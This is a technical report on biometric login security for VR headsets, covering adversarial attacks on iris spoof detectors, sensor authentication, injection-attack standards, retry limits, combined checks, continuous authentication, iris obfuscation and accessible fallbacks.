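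The method improved results in 12 of the 18 comparisons, sometimes by a large margin, and worsened them in four. Three of those four used the Notre Dame training set, by far the smallest, which Pal and colleagues suspect was too small to produce good altered images. A maker with few headset recordings could have the same problem.

Individual figures in the table are not very stable, because four of the six test sets contain fewer than 1,000 genuine images. In those sets, a rejection rate of 0.1% amounts to less than one image, so the threshold depends on the one or two genuine images that look most like fakes. A different sample of users could change it substantially.

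Ramachandra and Venkatesh later included the method in their own comparison, using 40 eyes and a custom sensor. They trained on one kind of attack at a time and tested on the other seven. In all eight rounds, the method had a lower average equal error rate than a standard detector of the same network family, so the benefit seems real. But at the fixed threshold they used, it still missed between 32% and 90% of the unfamiliar attacks on average. Augmentation reduces but does not remove the weakness against unfamiliar attacks that Dowling and colleagues and others found.

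None of these figures measures robustness to an attacker who studies the detector. Pal and colleagues calculated their altered images against the original detector and never attacked the retrained one. In the formula, the attacker's "max" depends on the current parameters θ, so the worst alteration may change every time the defender updates them. This kind of augmentation only adds the worst cases for an old θ to the training data. That can help prepare the detector for new cameras and lenses, which, unlike an attacker, don't react to it.

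### Attackers who know the defence

In the one-measurement example, suppose the attacker can raise each fake's measurement by up to 15 and knows that the threshold is 50. They raise each fake only to 51 where they can, and five get through. The developers then raise the threshold to 60 and retest with the same five altered fakes. All five fail, so the developers report that the defence stops every attack. But an attacker who knows the new threshold uses the full 15 and gets three fakes through. Old adversarial examples only test whether the boundary has moved, so finding out whether the new one is harder to cross takes an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

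Well-known defences for general image classifiers have failed against new attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the class probabilities produced by the first, seemed to stop nearly all the attacks of its time. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that succeeded against it every time. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, from the same year, they bypassed ten published methods for detecting altered inputs. These weren't biometric systems, but there is no obvious reason to expect a login detector built on the same kind of network to do better.

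Ogino and colleagues and Hagestedt and colleagues both attacked their retrained classifiers with new adversarial examples, which makes their results more credible than if they had reused old ones. But each team attacked its defence with much the same methods it had used in training. Someone outside the teams, using different methods, might find a weakness that neither experiment could reveal.

In their mouse experiment, Qin and colleagues tested a filter that passes on only the movements that identify the user well and that an attacker would have to copy closely. They tried it against an attacker who doesn't know which movements the filter keeps and against one who does. They report that it works better than adversarial training or defensive distillation. The idea would suit a headset login based on hand movement, which could ignore the gestures that are easiest to fake. But they used software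 for every attack, so the result still needs to be confirmed with people trying to perform the calculated movements.

An adaptive test of a headset login should give the testers a full description of the defence and, if possible, a copy of the classifier. A real attacker may have neither, but details leak, and the phone results show that attacks developed on a substitute classifier can also work on the real one. The testers should also gradually increase how much they may alter the sample. If the success rate stays near zero when they may alter it without limit, the attack is probably faulty, because they could then submit the user's own data.

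Testers need to present physical patterns to the headset's own cameras and attack the complete login process. They should repeat the test whenever the maker retrains the detector or the matcher.

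## Combining the defences in one login

The hardened iris detector that Ogino and colleagues tested still accepted about one in five altered fakes in the worst case. A maker therefore has to assume that some attacks will get past the detector and design the rest of the login to handle them.

### Protecting the path from sensor to matcher

Protecting the path from the sensor comes first because the other defences depend on it. An attacker who can insert data between the camera and the login software can choose the images that the spoof detector, the gaze check and the matcher receive.

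A secure processor, isolated from the one that runs apps, protects the template and the comparison. It also needs a way to tell whether an image really came from the headset's own camera. Sensor authentication provides one, and a typical design works like this:

1. In the factory, the maker gives the camera and the secure processor a shared secret key.
2. At each login, the processor sends the camera a new random number.
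3. The camera calculates a code from the key, the random number and the image, and sends the code with the image.
4. The processor repeats the calculation and rejects the image if the codes differ.

Software that lacks the key can't produce a valid code for a forged image. An old recording fails because its code matches an earlier random number. MoSign applies a similar principle to an avatar's movements. But the camera also produces a valid code when it photographs a printed iris, so the headset still needs presentation attack detection (PAD).

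The secure path that Android requires for its two stronger classes must stop attackers from reading raw biometric data as well as from inserting false data. An attacker who steals raw eye images could use them to make a fake later. *Trade-offs in Privacy-Preserving Eye Tracking through Iris Obfuscation* (Wang, Bozkir and Kasneci, 2025) reports that the Apple Vision Pro and HoloLens 2 withhold these images from app developers, while the Varjo XR-4 provides them. On a headset that provides raw eye images, an assessor should find out which apps can read them and whether the images show enough of the iris to match.

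If a remote service does the matching, the path also crosses the internet. NIST recommends matching on the user's device, because an attack on a central matcher could affect many people at once. A service that matches centrally must authenticate the sensor or device before capture and receive the sample over a protected channel. NIST also recommends checking the sensor's integrity, for example with an attestation, a digitally signed statement about a device's origin, condition and security features. An assessor should ask whether a headset's attestation covers the eye cameras or only the main processor.

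### What the injection standards cover

In November 2024, CEN, the European standards body, issued *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a provisional specification for testing defences against injection attacks. It is valid for an initial three years, and Sweden approved its own edition in February 2026. The specification gives guidance on detecting injected data and planning a test. It also includes trials with genuine users, which would expose a product that rejected everyone.

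The specification excludes presentation attacks and also the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that store keys. A good result would not show that a headset's secure processor keeps its keys safe. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, the specification deals with remote identity proofing, in which people prove who they are to a distant service. An attacker there typically uses their own phone or computer and has plenty of time to prepare it, so their position is much closer to that of a thief with a stolen headset than that of a visitor who has ten minutes with one.

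The international version, ISO's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft with almost the same scope. Specialists in biometrics and information security are writing it together, starting from the European text, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication year. ISO's broader standard on evaluating the security of biometric systems (2025) leaves out requirements on databases and communication channels. A headset maker therefore needs separate evidence on presentation attacks, on injection attacks, and on the secure processor and its connections.

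Regulation is making injection tests more common, though not for headsets. Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* on rules from ETSI, another European standards body, for providers of services such as legally recognised electronic signatures. These providers need tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and matcher performance by the end of 2026. In the United States, Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added injection attack detection to its criteria. A supplier may be able to show an assessor a result from one of these schemes, but the result would apply to a phone or webcam unless the laboratory tested the headset itself.

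### Limiting the number of tries

A limit on failed tries works very well against strangers but much less well against a good fake. At Apple's claimed false match probability of 1 in 1,000,000, a random stranger has about a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of getting in within five tries. A fake that works 7% of the time has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.93⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries, if the tries are independent.

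| Rule | Failed tries allowed | Chance that a 7% fake gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Android, Classes 1 and 2 | 3, then a PIN, pattern or password | 20% |
| Apple, Optic ID | 5, then the passcode | 30% |
| NIST, login without adequate PAD | 5, then a delay before each further try, up to 50 in all | 30% in the first 5, 97% in 50 |
| NIST, login with adequate PAD | 10, then a delay before each further try, up to 100 in all | 52% in the first 10, over 99% in 100 |

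*The last column assumes independent tries. Android's table of classes gives no number of tries for Class 3.*

NIST's delay is at least 30 seconds. If the visitor is left alone with a headset for ten minutes and each try takes 20 seconds, the rule for logins with PAD allows ten tries in the first 200 seconds and, with a 30-second delay before each, eight more in the time left. If a fake works 7% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of the 18 succeeds is about 73%. NIST describes its numbers as upper limits, and a headset maker has good reason to stay well below them.

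As in a spoofing test, repeated tries with one fake against one person are not independent. Suppose a fake works 70% of the time against one user in ten and never against the other nine. The average success rate is still 7%, but five tries raise the share of users whose headsets the attacker can open to only about 10%. An attacker who learns from each failure may instead have a better chance on the fifth try than on the first. Testers can account for both effects by making a full series of tries against each person, up to the product's limit, and reporting how many series end in a success.

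They should also check when the failure count resets. Apple counts consecutive failures, and NIST recommends disregarding earlier failures once the user logs in successfully. A colleague could then make four tries a day, staying under the limit, while the owner's logins reset the count. Over ten days that would be 40 tries, and a fake that works on 7% of tries would succeed at least once in about 95% of such campaigns if the tries were independent. A simple precaution would be to tell the owner, at the next login, about any failed tries.

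Time limits matter most after a theft. Apple requires the passcode in these situations, among others:

- after a restart
- when nobody has unlocked the device for more than 48 hours
- when nobody has used the passcode for 156 hours (six and a half days) or biometrics for four hours
- after a remote lock command
- after five failed biometric tries

Under the 156-hour rule, an owner who always uses Optic ID still has to enter the passcode about once a week, typically after a night's sleep. The 48-hour rule gives a thief two days at most. Under FIDO's definitions, the more demanding attacks can take up to a week to prepare, so a thief who starts after the theft may run out of time. Android's strongest class allows up to 72 hours, and the others allow 24.

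Apple makes one exception on the Vision Pro. Owners can switch on a feature that lets a nearby iPhone enable Optic ID after a restart without the passcode. A tester should try this with the owner's phone in the next room.

Some actions always require the passcode, including software updates, erasing the device and changing the passcode settings. Optic ID's settings are on the same page as the passcode's, so a visitor who fools the iris check probably can't enrol their own eyes.

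All these rules rely on the passcode being harder to attack than the biometric. For a PIN that activates a login key, NIST requires at least four characters, recommends six, and allows no more than ten consecutive failures. Ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit code and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit code. But many people choose 123456, so NIST recommends blocking common codes. On a headset, someone watching the user enter the passcode is a bigger worry than guessing. In the *PassWalk* experiment, 21.5% of observation attacks succeeded against a password typed on a virtual keyboard, about three times the 7% assumed for the fake iris.

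### Requiring more than one check

Combining two checks changes both how often a login accepts strangers and how often it rejects genuine users. As an invented example, suppose an iris check accepts 1% of strangers and rejects 3% of genuine users, while a hand-movement check accepts 2% and rejects 4%. Suppose also that the two checks make their errors independently.

| Rule | Strangers accepted | Genuine users rejected |
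|---|---|---|
| Iris only | 1% | 3% |
| Hand movement only | 2% | 4% |
| Both must pass | 0.02% | 6.9% |
| Either is enough | 3.0% | 0.12% |

Requiring a user to pass both checks multiplies the acceptance rates, giving 0.02% (0.01 × 0.02), but it also raises the rejection rate for genuine users to 6.9% (1 − 0.97 × 0.96). If a headset worn crookedly spoils both samples, the errors overlap and the rejection rate is between 4% and 6.9%. Accepting a pass on either check is more convenient, but an attacker then needs to defeat only the easier one.

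How much a second check helps against deliberate attacks depends on whether the attacker needs a separate attack to pass it. Suppose a fake iris passes 7% of the time and an imitation of the user's hand movement passes 20%. An attacker who needs both succeeds in 1.4% of attempts if the results are independent. But an attacker who can inject a recorded iris image can probably inject recorded movement too, so the second check adds little protection against injection. Narkar and David-John also aimed a single attack at two checks, using altered eye images that combined the victim's iris with the attacker's own eye movements.

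Adding a second check can make a login weaker. To bring rejections back down to 3%, the maker might loosen both thresholds, and the fake iris might then pass the iris check 10% of the time instead of 7%. An attacker whose method also defeats the second check would then get in more often than if the login used the original iris check alone.

Averaging the scores has a similar weakness. Suppose the iris counts for 80% and gaze for 20%, and the login accepts an average of 75 or more. A fake that scores 95 on the iris and only 30 on gaze averages 82 and gets in. Setting a minimum for each score, such as 50 for gaze, would stop it, but it would also reject more genuine users.

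An extra factor only helps against attackers who don't already have it. NIST requires a physical authenticator alongside biometrics, and this can be a secret key built into the device. A key inside the headset keeps out a remote attacker, but not the visitor or the thief, who both have the headset. NIST also requires the biometric check that activates a login key to be separate from unlocking the device, even if both use the same trait, so someone who picks up an unlocked headset still has to pass a biometric check before using the owner's accounts.

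### Checking after the login

A login checks who is wearing the headset only at that moment, and someone else may put it on later. The simplest remedy is to detect when the headset is taken off. Apple's Optic ID does this by continuing to track the eye area after a login. Zhong and colleagues recommend going further and recognising the wearer throughout the session. After a strict login, the headset repeats an easier check, updates the template as the session continues, and asks for another strict login if the wearer fails.

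Small error rates add up when a check is repeated. If a check wrongly fails the owner 1% of the time and the headset runs it once a minute, the owner has a 45% chance of at least one interruption per hour. Waiting for three failures in a row reduces this to about 1 in 17,000 if failures are independent. They often aren't, because an owner who lies down or removes their glasses may fail several checks in succession. Waiting also gives an intruder at least two minutes before the headset reacts, enough time to buy something or read a message.

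The response should therefore depend on what the wearer is doing. After one poor score, the headset could let a game continue but require a new iris check before a purchase. After several poor scores, it could hide private data and lock. Android has a useful rule for weak signals like these. Since Android 10, its "trust agents", software that judges whether the phone is still with its owner, can keep a phone unlocked for longer but can't unlock it.

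Recognition during ordinary use also doesn't show that the wearer agreed to anything. NIST therefore requires a separate act, such as tapping a button, and gives the example of a phone's front camera, which may capture the user's face for other reasons. The same reasoning applies to payments and sign-ins on a headset, because its eye cameras run all the time.

Zhong and colleagues collected results for several designs that they consider suitable for continuous use:

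| Signal | Accuracy | Participants | What the user needs to be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements in response to images | 93.1% | 30 | See |
| Iris images | 93.65% | 152 | See |
| Brain activity in response to images | 95.46% | 179 | See |
| Echoes of sound in the ear canal | 94.19% | 20 | Hear |
| Sound travelling through the skull | 97% | 10 | Hear |
| Pupil response to sound | 99.09% | 32 | Perform an action |

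The eye-movement design prompted a response about every five seconds. Seventy percent of its users felt continuously protected, and 62% found it unobtrusive. The ear-canal design reached 98% with three seconds of continuous sampling, while the pupil design took seven seconds.

These figures show that the signals differ between people, but they are a poor guide to how well a login would work over a whole session. At 97% accuracy, a headset that checked the wearer's identity once a minute would be wrong about twice an hour, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether those errors would interrupt the owner or admit an intruder. A better test would have a second person take over the headset mid-session, first behaving normally and then imitating the owner, and measure how long the headset took to lock. It should also include a change of application, because Baldoni and colleagues' recognition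 software was right no more than 30% of the time when people switched games.

Updating the template continuously also makes it more likely to include the behaviour of an intruder the system wrongly accepted. Updating it only from samples taken shortly after a strict login would reduce this risk.

### Hiding the iris from apps

Every extra check is a reason to collect more data about the wearer. One way to protect wearers is to disguise the iris in eye images before apps receive them. Wang and colleagues compared five methods, using headset images of 152 people for recognition and a second headset dataset for gaze. They trained two recognisers, an ordinary neural network and one that works from the style of the iris texture, and tested both on altered images.

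| Alteration, at its strongest setting | Person recognised correctly (ordinary, style-based) | Accepted as someone else (ordinary, style-based) | Gaze error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2%, 97.8% | 0.1%, 0% | 3.2° |
| Blurring | 94.9%, 96.3% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 3.2° |
| Added noise | 94.8%, 96.3% | 0.1%, 0% | 3.3° |
| Lower resolution | 27.8%, 2.6% | 0.9%, 0.5% | 5.3° |
| Iris swap (the "rubber sheet" method) | 6.9%, 2.5% | 24.5%, 36.9% | 19.6° |
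| Transfer of another iris's style | 69.6%, 6.4% | 1.2%, 6.2% | 3.3° |

*Gaze error is for software that estimates gaze from the appearance of the whole eye.*

Blurring barely affected recognition, whereas in an earlier experiment that Giaretta describes, a blurring filter made irises unrecognisable. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to the older recognition methods in earlier work, which handled distortion less well than today's networks.

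The iris swap hid people's identities best, but it replaced each person's iris with another real participant's. The altered image could therefore pass as that participant, and the ordinary network's false acceptance rate rose from 0.1% to 24.5%. A privacy filter that uses real irises could produce images that help an attacker impersonate someone. An invented iris should carry less risk, though the benchmark didn't include one. The swap also ruined gaze estimates based on the whole eye but hardly changed those based on its outlines.

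Wang and colleagues call the increase in attack success from their own style transfer method negligible. That seems too mild a description of a rise from 0% to 6.2% with the style-based recogniser, since Android allows up to 7% for its strongest biometric class. The ordinary network still recognised 69.6% of people. None of these rates applies directly to a login, because the recognisers chose among 152 known people and had no fake detector.

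A headset can hide the iris from apps and still use it for login. The secure path can take the original images for matching, while apps receive only gaze directions or altered images. The headset has to alter the images before any app can read them, and the matcher should never accept the altered version.

### Users who can't use the trait

Any biometric trait excludes some users, and requiring two excludes more. If 1% of users can't use the iris check and a different 2% can't make the hand movement, a login that requires both permanently locks out 3%. An average false rejection rate can hide this because it combines users who fail every time with users who are rarely rejected.

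Apple lets people enrol only one eye in Optic ID. It suggests that blind and low-vision users enrol by directing their gaze towards the centre of the display, and it offers the passcode where Optic ID isn't feasible. Kamarushi (2026), in *Biometric authentication still needs an accessible fallback*, draws on research with blind and low-vision users and argues that accessibility is strongest when designers build it into the interaction itself.

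A fallback also has to be as secure as the login it replaces. A blind user who enters a passcode with spoken feedback may reveal it to anyone in the room unless only the user can hear the feedback. Someone with limited hand movement may enter a passcode slowly enough for an onlooker to memorise it. These users rely on the fallback every day, so its weaknesses affect them far more than they affect other people.

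The fallback also affects everyone else's security, because an attacker can usually choose it too. Suppose a combined iris and movement check lets in 1.4% of attacks, and a passcode that the attacker has watched the user enter lets in 5%. An attacker who tries both gets in about 6.3% of the time if the results are independent, mostly through the passcode. Testers should therefore attack the fallback with the same visitors, cameras and time limits that they use for the biometric check, and include disabled users among the people whose passcodes the attackers try to learn.
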